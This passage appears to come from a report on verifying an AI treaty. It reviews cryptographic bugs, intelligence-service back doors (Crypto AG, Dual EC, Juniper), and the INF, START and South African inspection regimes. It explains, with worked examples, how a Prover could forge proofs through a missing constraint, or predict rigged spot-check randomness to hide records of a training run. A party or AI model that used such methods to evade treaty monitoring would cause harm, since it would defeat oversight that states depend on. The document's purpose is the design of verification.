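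Zcash had a partial safeguard outside the proofs. The amounts entering and leaving its private pool are public, so if counterfeiters had withdrawn enough fake coins, anyone could have seen that more coins had left the pool than entered it. Fake coins that stayed in the pool would have gone unnoticed. A proof about AI training has no similar check unless the Verifier measures something else, such as the data centre's electricity use.

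The more common kind of bug is a missing equation. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a family of short zero-knowledge proofs. Most were in the circuit, the set of equations, or constraints, that represents the computation. About 96% of the circuit bugs were missing or insufficient constraints.

Here is an example of the sort that could affect a proof about a neural network, which has to scale down and round its numbers after each multiplication. To divide 1,734 by 100, the Prover supplies a quotient of 17 and a remainder of 34, and the circuit checks that

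$$1734 = 100 \times 17 + 34.$$

It must also check that the remainder is between 0 and 99. If the programmer forgets this check, a Prover can claim a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 1,234, which also satisfies the equation. By doing this at many points, the Prover could alter the model's answers and still produce a valid proof. Ordinary tests, which use an honest Prover and correct inputs, would not reveal the omission.

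In April 2025 developers fixed a flaw in Solana, another cryptocurrency network that used the Fiat–Shamir shortcut, in this case to check confidential transfers. The software left some of the Prover's values out of the hash that generates the "random" number. An attacker could have chosen those values after seeing the number and then created tokens at will, though nobody is known to have done so.

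Thieves did exploit a similar weakness in early 2026. The developers of FoomCash, a cryptocurrency lottery, had skipped a step in setting up its proof system, which left two numbers equal that should have been different. People using forged proofs withdrew tokens worth about $2.3 million. The proofs passed verification, and the theft was discovered because the money was missing, whereas a Prover that forged a proof about a training run would leave no such sign.

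### Formally verified code

Advocates of cryptography can reasonably answer much of this record by pointing to formal verification. Programmers write a precise specification of what the code should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input, whereas testing tries only a sample. Lazar and colleagues noted in 2014 that the tools for verifying basic algorithms could handle only inputs of a fixed length. In 2017 Mozilla put formally verified cryptography into Firefox, and Google has since used verified arithmetic in Chrome.

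Verification can rule out memory errors in the code it covers, so it would have prevented Heartbleed. It can also prove that a program's sequence of operations doesn't depend on its secrets, which removes the most common source of timing leaks. For zero-knowledge circuits, it can show that each set of inputs allows only one result. A circuit missing the check on the remainder would fail that test because it would allow several answers for 1,734 divided by 100.

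Verifying Infineon's library might not have prevented ROCA, because the mistake was in the design. The verified code could have produced exactly the primes its designers specified and still been insecure. A specification that required nearly uniform random primes would have exposed the flaw, but someone had to think of including that requirement. The same problem arises when a circuit correctly proves the wrong thing about a training run. A proof about software also cannot create unpredictable data inside a router that has just started, or show that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem.

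Formally verified software can still fail because of the unverified code and hardware around it. In late 2025 Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a library known for its formal verification, gave wrong results on some ARM processors because of an error in a small piece of unverified code that stood in for a missing processor instruction. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail also exploit weaknesses outside the verified code.

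A Verifier has an advantage over the owner of a certified chip because it runs the proof checker on its own computer. Bugs in the Prover's software therefore mostly threaten the Prover, by leaking its secrets or making honest proofs fail. The Verifier's guarantee depends on the circuit, the setup and the checker. Both states can inspect all three before signing an agreement, and each can write its own checker. A separate checker would not have protected Zcash, however, because any correct checker would have accepted the counterfeit proofs.

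## How intelligence services have subverted and exploited cryptography

Most of the flaws in the last section were unintentional. Intelligence services have also weakened cryptography on purpose, by buying a manufacturer, writing a standard or altering a product, and have exploited weaknesses that others left behind. Parties to an AI treaty would face these same services, so the services' record is a better guide to the threat than attacks by academics or thieves.

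### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020), published in The Washington Post, reconstructs the operation from a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history by German officials. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity.

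The arrangement began in 1951, when Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an all-electronic machine that the NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked endless and random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that named no owner. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

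Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. Its customers included Iran, Iraq, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and the United Nations. The rigging sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds. In some periods, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines. The agency read the Egyptian president's messages home during the Camp David peace talks in 1978 and intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq war.

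The two services required each rigged algorithm to pass the usual statistical tests, and its weakness had to look like a mistake if anyone found it. Some of the company's engineers still became suspicious. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic.

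Customers had suspicions too, but most kept buying. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto AG machines had exposed its communications. The company sent its scientific adviser, who secretly worked for the two agencies, to say that the NSA had probably cracked a different, outdated device. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, then resumed buying almost immediately. The case frightened the Germans, who sold their share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. According to current and former officials, the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Newspapers had published parts of the story in the 1990s, but the agencies' ownership of the company stayed secret until February 2020.

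Crypto AG appeared to be the kind of neutral-country supplier that two rivals might turn to if they distrusted each other's chips. The Soviet Union and China suspected its Western ties and never bought from it, which protected their own messages, although the Americans learned a good deal about them from the messages of countries that dealt with them. Aarne and Petrie's proposal that each bloc build its own guarantee processor would give both sides similar protection.

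### The two constants in Dual EC

An intelligence service that shapes a standard can reach many manufacturers without owning any of them. Dual EC DRBG, or Dual EC for short, is a random number generator that the NSA provided and NIST standardised in June 2006. It uses two public constants, $P$ and $Q$, from an elliptic-curve group like those used for commitments. The generator also keeps a secret number $s$, called its state. At each step it calculates

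$$\text{output} = Q^s, \qquad \text{next state} = P^s.$$

(The real generator converts each result to an ordinary number and drops 16 bits of the output.) Working out $s$ from an output means solving the discrete logarithm problem, so an ordinary eavesdropper learns nothing useful. But whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number $d$ first and made $P = Q^d$. In that case

$$(Q^s)^d = (Q^d)^s = P^s.$$

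Raising a single output to the power $d$ gives the generator's next state, and with it all the later outputs.

The same trick works with small numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let $Q = 5$ and $d = 3$, so $P$ is $5^3 = 125$, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is $5^7$, which leaves 17, and the next state is $10^7$, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows $d$ can calculate $17^3$, which also leaves 14. That is the next state, so the eavesdropper can predict the next output, $5^{14}$, which leaves 13. With the real generator, the eavesdropper must also guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts.

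A hidden relation of this kind could defeat a treaty's spot checks, as Debian's flaw could. If the Verifier chose which records to check using a random number generator whose secret the Prover knew, the Prover might predict the later choices from the first few and put its false records among those that would not be checked.

### From warning to withdrawal

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the algorithm became a standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where $Q$ came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate $d$. Johnson added that $Q$ could have been generated differently, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and barred him from discussing it publicly.

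NIST eventually added instructions for users to generate their own constants, but it advised against doing so, and its rules barred any product that did from FIPS 140 certification.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door in Dual EC. NIST told critics that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the algorithm. Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely sold library from RSA Security. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it, because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased.

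The explanation began to emerge in September 2013, when newspapers reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The New York Times wrote that the agency's memos appeared to confirm that it had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST dropped the algorithm in 2014. Physics World reported that outside experts who reviewed the affair at NIST's request concluded that NIST lacked independence and had uncritically followed the NSA's wishes.

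Nobody has published $d$ or proved that the NSA kept it. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted the algorithm for its own use and was happy for others to choose different constants, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that the certification rule discouraged this. The NSA's authorship and the ban on discussing a safer $Q$ are documented. The agency's ability to read the output is an inference, but an innocent explanation would also have to account for the memos and the payment.

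The back door would have worked. A team including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen replaced the constants in four software libraries with ones whose $d$ they knew, then tested the libraries. On a small computing cluster, they recovered the secrets of an encrypted web connection in under three seconds when it used one version of BSAFE and in about an hour when it used another. If an AI chip used such a generator to pick the temporary number $k$ for its ECDSA signatures, anyone who knew $d$ could calculate the chip's attestation key.

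### A mobile cipher with 24 bits missing

GEA-1, a 1998 cipher that protected early mobile internet connections, has a 64-bit key. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022) presented an attack that takes only $2^{40}$ steps, about 17 million times fewer than trying every key. The attack works because of an unusual interaction between the cipher's components and the way it loads the key. The researchers thought this interaction was very unlikely to have happened by chance, and inferred that somebody had deliberately limited the cipher to 40 bits of security and hidden the limit.

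There is evidence that GEA-1 was weakened to comply with export rules. Lecture slides from UC San Diego quote a design requirement that the algorithm should be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, which did not allow strong encryption. After the attack was published, a spokesperson for ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, told the news site Motherboard that export rules had limited GEA-1's strength. Users could not tell that their 64-bit key gave them only 40 bits of security, and any intelligence service that knew about the weakness could have read the traffic. No public evidence shows that an intelligence service designed it.

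### Juniper's replaced constant

The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between an organisation's offices or staff. In 2008 it added Dual EC to the firewalls' software. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected back door, but the US Department of Defense made some future contracts conditional on including the algorithm. Bloomberg's sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, and the department declined to discuss the matter.

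Juniper believed it had two safeguards. It used its own value of $Q$ instead of the NSA's, and it meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Running Dual EC set a shared counter to a value that made the program skip the second generator. The laboratory that certified the product had not noticed this error.

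The 2008 release also lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to reconstruct Dual EC's state, so the old length would have prevented the attack. Checkoway and colleagues could not tell from the software why Juniper's engineers made these changes, and Juniper has not explained them or revealed how it generated its own $Q$.

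In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's systems and replaced that $Q$ with another value. The only other change they needed to redirect the back door was to update a built-in test to match. Anyone who knew the $d$ for the new constant could record VPN traffic and decrypt it. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers, including American government agencies, for more than three years. It announced the discovery in December 2015, and its first repair only restored the old constant.

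Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on a real firewall. They installed a $Q$ for which they knew $d$, then decrypted individual VPN connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

The evidence about the intruders is weaker than the evidence about the code. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted the NSA's mechanism, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to China's government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. As of 2021, no victim other than Juniper had come forward, and the attack would have left no trace in the recorded traffic.

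If Bloomberg's account is right, the Pentagon pressed an American company to install a suspected American back door, and Chinese hackers then altered it to work for them instead. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". A state that plants such a weakness in shared treaty equipment has to keep its secret number safe and prevent its rival from altering the equipment.

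### Shared primes and a forged update

Intelligence services can also exploit weaknesses that they did not plant. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret key over a public line by doing arithmetic with a large prime number. Many servers used the same few primes, because the prime is public anyway and sharing it seemed harmless. Most of the computation in the most efficient known attack depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and then break each connection that uses the prime with little further computation.

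*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Logjam attack, demonstrated it on a 512-bit prime, and estimated what a state could do with the 1,024-bit primes then in common use. Breaking the most common one would expose connections to 18% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Breaking a second would expose connections to 66% of VPN servers and 26% of SSH servers. *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, an article by members of the same team, estimates that a machine able to break one 1,024-bit prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars.

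Adrian and colleagues found that leaked descriptions of the NSA's attacks on VPNs were consistent with such a machine. They estimated that a state could have afforded to build one, but they had no document showing that the NSA had done so, and the agency may have used other methods, such as stealing keys. Longer primes defeat the method, but sharing parameters still increases the reward for breaking them. If 10,000 monitoring devices all depend on one number, a Prover can justify spending 10,000 times as much to break it.

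Flame, a spying program that security companies found on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries in 2012, used a forged certificate to pass itself off as an official Windows update. The forged certificate had the same MD5 hash as a genuine one that Flame's developers had obtained in early 2010 from a Microsoft licensing service. The service was still using MD5 more than a year after researchers had shown how to forge certificates that relied on it. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had worked on that 2008 demonstration, analysed Flame's certificate and found that its developers had used a collision method nobody had published.

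The forgery and the new method are well established. The Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame, but neither government confirmed it. This case is more relevant than the eavesdropping operations to a Verifier that relies on signed software, because the victims' computers checked a false signature and accepted it.

### Why the victims rarely noticed

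All these systems seemed to work normally. Rigged Crypto AG machines encrypted and decrypted messages, and GEA-1 encrypted phone traffic. Outsiders could discover Debian's accidental flaw by collecting and comparing keys, but Checkoway and colleagues note that no such test would have exposed Juniper's altered constant. To anyone who doesn't know $d$, the output looks the same whoever chose $Q$.

Some victims became suspicious of their encryption only because of how their enemies used the decrypted messages. Iran started to worry about its Crypto AG machines in 1986, after President Ronald Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. If a Prover forged an attestation or a proof, there would be no similar clue that something was wrong.

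Public suspicion didn't always stop people from using a system either. Dual EC stayed in NIST's standard for more than six years after the 2007 warning, and Juniper adopted it during that time. Many governments kept their Crypto AG machines in the 1990s and later because they never got around to replacing them.

In each case, otherwise unconnected people trusted the same company, standard, update service or prime number. States that want to keep secrets can avoid this by designing their own ciphers, as the Soviet Union did. But when states want to verify each other's claims, the Verifier has to be able to check what the Prover's equipment produces, so they need at least some common standards and a way to write them without trusting each other.

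### Defences against planted weaknesses

Designers can generate a constant in a way that leaves them no freedom to choose it. For Dual EC, they could have hashed a published phrase and converted the result into $Q$. Anyone could have repeated the calculation, and the designers would have known no more about $d$ than anyone else, because finding it would have meant solving the discrete logarithm problem. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described this remedy in a patent application in January 2005, before NIST adopted the standard.

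Publishing how constants were derived gives less protection if the designer secretly knows how to break some of them. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues analysed this danger for elliptic curves in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014). Suppose one curve in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows about. The designer can try different plausible phrases and hashing methods until one combination gives a weak curve, which would take about a million attempts, and then publish that combination. The more explanations the public would accept, the easier this is. Two rival states can make it much harder by first agreeing on the procedure and then each contributing part of the phrase. They should commit to their parts before revealing them, so that neither can choose its part after seeing the other's.

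They can generate random numbers for spot checks in the same way. Each side commits to a number, and then they add the two. The Prover cannot predict the sum as long as the Verifier's number is random. The Verifier can generate its number with dice if it distrusts every available computer.

Open competitions expose the whole design to scrutiny. NIST chose AES, designed by two Belgians, from 15 submissions after inviting rival teams to attack one another's work. By contrast, the standards documents for Dual EC named no designer, and NIST allowed only six and a half weeks for comments on its draft. Publishing Crypto AG's algorithms would probably have exposed their weaknesses too, since the company's own engineers easily spotted them once they could examine the algorithms.

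An unexplained constant doesn't prove sabotage. In the 1970s the NSA helped to alter the tables inside DES, the predecessor of AES, and many people suspected a back door. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack, which the altered tables resisted well. The NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. Outsiders took about fifteen years to learn that the change to the tables was helpful, and two hostile governments are unlikely to wait that long to resolve a similar suspicion.

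Competitions and published derivations have made it much harder to plant something like Dual EC in a major standard. But they can't reveal an attack that its discoverers keep secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing with the weaknesses they found in 2026, or stop anyone from tampering with a finished product. To detect tampering, both states could approve the source code, build the program separately and compare its hash with the one the device reports. The hashes would then differ after a change like the one at Juniper, provided that the device reports its true hash.

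## The case for inspection, and regimes that held between rivals

Inspectors can count missiles, or racks of AI chips, without relying on any electronics that the Prover supplies. They need a list of what should be there, permission to enter, and tools simple enough for both sides to examine. A stolen attestation key or a weakness in elliptic curves wouldn't affect their count. Hostile governments have also accepted inspectors for decades, even at nuclear missile bases, while no two rivals have yet relied on an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to check a treaty.

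Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared three groups of agreements: those that keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely adopted system has no known major failure and detected the few serious cheating attempts that have come to light. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably in Iraq before 1991. The test-ban system relies on about 300 sensor stations, so its record is weak evidence of how well inspectors work.

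Scher and Thiergart propose using physical access in place of the technical methods that aren't ready yet, which is most of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work compares the proposed data-centre visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty.

One of their proposals is to check how chips are used by inspecting how they are connected. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users in text send out very little. A treaty could therefore let the Prover connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would check the wiring and network equipment without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

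### How two rivals verified the INF treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the two sides checked each other's compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment. They included the coordinates and a diagram of every site, and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. According to an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 130 sites, and the United States declared 846 missiles and 31 sites.

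In July and August 1988 inspectors visited all these sites to check the lists. A team of ten would land at an agreed airport and wait at least four hours before naming the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with the inspectors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print. The teams recorded facts, and only governments could judge whether those facts amounted to a violation.

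Each host country then removed its missiles' nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which the treaty let it keep, and blew up, burned, crushed or cut apart the rest while the other side's inspectors watched. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, the United States sent 129 teams to observe this work. The Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20, the missile that had most alarmed Western Europe, in May 1991. By then the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

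Inspectors also had to make sure that missiles did not return. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to current and former sites for the first three years, then 15 a year, and finally 10. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reports that, over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all types and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540. The American inspection agency started with a budget of about $120 million a year.

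### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Destroying old missiles would achieve little if a factory went on making new ones. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why the two were hard to tell apart. Both had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the Americans had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed container.

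Up to 30 Americans therefore lived outside the plant and watched its gates day and night. They could patrol the perimeter and weigh and measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. To reciprocate, the United States offered a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its Pershing II missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same job there.

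CargoScan, an X-ray system for measuring a missile through its canister, was the most complicated instrument at Votkinsk and caused the most trouble. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about its safety, data storage and operating procedures, and would not agree that it was ready for use. When a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant on March 1, the two sides kept it in a building in the American compound while their governments argued. On March 9 the Soviets took it away without a scan, and two more railcars followed the same day.

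The Americans inspected all three by hand, using tape measures, and had the first canister opened. The US Secretary of State protested to Moscow, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. CargoScan was working under revised procedures by the end of the month, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Manual inspection got the inspectors through the dispute only because both governments wanted the treaty to survive.

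### Serial numbers and surprise visits

After 1991 a single SS-20 in either country's forces would have proved a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, was harder to check because it limited the number of long-range missiles and bombers without banning them. An inspector who saw a missile of a permitted type had to find out whether it had been declared.

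The negotiators dealt with mobile missiles by giving each one a unique identifier, a permanent serial number that each side recorded in a shared database. Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and hides 20 more. Inspectors who only count will find the right number at every base, even if the state sometimes brings in a hidden missile to replace one under repair. With serial numbers, the replacement would carry either a number that isn't on the list or one that belongs to another missile.

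START also required both sides to share most of the data that missiles transmit during flight tests. Inspectors could visit named plants to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. Gate monitoring continued at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to the American defence agency DTRA.

New START replaced it in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes a cheaper system, without the permanent monitors at Votkinsk. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, so that American satellites could follow it. Every missile, mobile or not, and every bomber now had a unique identifier.

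Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number was still clear.

Because inspectors chose which missile to check, the Prover had to keep every missile ready. If a tenth of a country's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 10%. Negotiators could accept those odds because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of 1,550.

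The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused. The Arms Control Association quotes Russia's complaint that the American terms created "unilateral advantages for the United States". In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

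### Reconstructing South Africa's bombs

South Africa gave inspectors a different problem, because it had already taken its weapons apart. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and the IAEA began checking its declared material that autumn. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

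The inspectors had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the weapons-grade uranium it had ever made. In interviews published as PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the former IAEA inspector Rich Hooper recalls working on this "completeness problem" at the enrichment plant.

Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large quantity of waste that still contains a little of it. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so inspectors can calculate how much product a plant should have made. If $F$ is the weight of uranium fed in, and $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, then the weight of the product is

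$$P = F\,\frac{x_F - x_W}{x_P - x_W}.$$

In an invented example, a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into a 90% product. If the waste contains 0.46% uranium-235, the plant made 280 kilograms of product, but if it contains 0.41%, the plant made 336 kilograms. The 56-kilogram difference is about as much as one South African bomb contained, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the waste could conceal enough uranium for a bomb.

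The IAEA compared its measurements with years of operating records from the plant. It also interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited the buildings they had used, and supervised the sealing of two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. In 1993 it concluded that the uranium-235 added up, given the uncertainty normal in such data. It took until 2010 to conclude more broadly that the country had no undeclared nuclear material.

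South Africa is the best evidence that inspectors can reconstruct the past, but it was an unusually helpful Prover. It wanted to be believed and offered access to any site the inspectors reasonably asked to see. A government that wanted to keep one bomb might have falsified its records.

The method has a close parallel in AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its work and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A 5% error would leave 4.4 million of them unexplained, more than the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024.

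### What the clean record covered

INF inspectors could visit only the places on the list, and the table shows similar gaps in the other regimes.

| Regime | What inspectors could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 to 2001 | Declared missiles, their destruction, and traffic leaving one plant on each side | Unlisted sites, and the warheads taken from destroyed missiles |
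| START, 1994 to 2009 | Declared missiles and bombers, and traffic leaving certain plants | Most unlisted sites, and warheads in storage |
| New START, 2011 to 2020 | Serial numbers, and the warheads on one chosen missile per visit | Unlisted sites, and warheads in storage |
| South Africa, from 1991 | Nuclear material, plant records and former weapons sites | Material that never entered the records, unless the balance was visibly wrong |

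American officials knew about the gap in the INF treaty when they signed it. The declassified file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech in which Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation earlier in the talks, conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time would offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on its own territory. Nitze argued that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value because the Soviets could not test them or train crews without the United States noticing.

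The United States did not know how many missiles the Soviets might be hiding. According to a newspaper report in the same CIA file, the CIA had estimated 550 to 600 SS-20s before the Soviets declared about 650, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency believed there were 1,000 to 1,200. Inspectors confirmed the declared missiles but had no right to search for others. No hidden stock of SS-20s has been found since.

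The INF Treaty also bound only two countries. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany owned SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Richter notes that the Soviet Union's allies and West Germany destroyed their own shorter-range missiles between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's inspections.

### Would the parties have complied anyway?

The INF treaty gave Moscow something it badly wanted, the removal of the Pershing II missile. An American critic of the treaty, in an article in the CIA file, objected to losing a missile that could hit Soviet targets within 10 to 12 minutes, and added that the Soviets could simply aim SS-25s at the SS-20s' old targets. These objections also suggest that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

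New START offers a rough test of how much inspections matter, because its limits stayed in force for almost six years without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) cites US government reports that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale after suspending its participation, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would hold, so Russia apparently had reasons other than inspections to stay near them.

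Satellites still could not fully replace inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2023 that without inspections the United States could not precisely verify how many warheads Russia had deployed. In a report by Kelemen (2023), Steven Pifer of Stanford University warned that a long gap in inspections would raise questions about the ability to deter cheating. Inspections can also keep a government willing to comply, because a state that can see its rival keeping the rules has less reason to break them first.

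### A radar and a missile that intelligence found

Much of the verification relied on national technical means, even while inspectors were active. Under the INF treaty, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and bring the launchers or missiles into view. The Soviets had to do so within six hours and leave the roofs open until 12 hours after the request. The United States could then check the base by satellite without sending anyone in, though this required the Prover's help.

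In two of the best-known violations of American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties, intelligence found the evidence without inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help to guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to demolish it. The treaty had no on-site inspections, and satellites found the radar only after several years of construction, even though its size made it easy to see by satellite.

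Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was much harder to identify. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised its tests. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, which the INF treaty permitted for weapons intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

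The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the case doesn't show that inspectors failed. Inspectors might not have helped much, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its casing. American officials dismissed Russia's display of the canister and launcher in January 2019 for that reason.

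Inspectors at a data centre, who cannot see what the chips are computing, would face the same limitation.

### Conditions that favour inspection

Inspection worked best with large objects that were easy to count. An SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, so an INF inspector could ignore anything smaller than a lorry. Several AI chips can fit in a suitcase, but a training run needs thousands of them, with matching power supply and cooling, so counting still makes sense for large sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training a model across many locations could force inspectors to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

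The approach used at Votkinsk may transfer to AI chips better than the search for sites. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and monitors at their gates could record each chip's serial number before it went to a data centre. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, whose government China does not recognise. INF inspectors also needed the consent of third countries, but the United States had a much easier negotiation, obtaining it from the five European allies that hosted its missiles.

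Reciprocity kept the inspections going but also limited them. Each side treated visiting inspectors well partly because its own people were at the other side's bases, and neither would ask for more access than it was willing to give. Once Russia felt, or said it felt, that its inspectors no longer had equal access, it stopped admitting American ones. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future, and suggests agreements that rely on satellites and other remote sensors.

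The inspected party also has to be able to accept what an inspection reveals. INF inspectors mostly examined weapons that were about to be destroyed, and they stayed outside the plant that made new ones. Under New START, host countries covered their warheads during inspections. An AI company risks more by admitting inspectors, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

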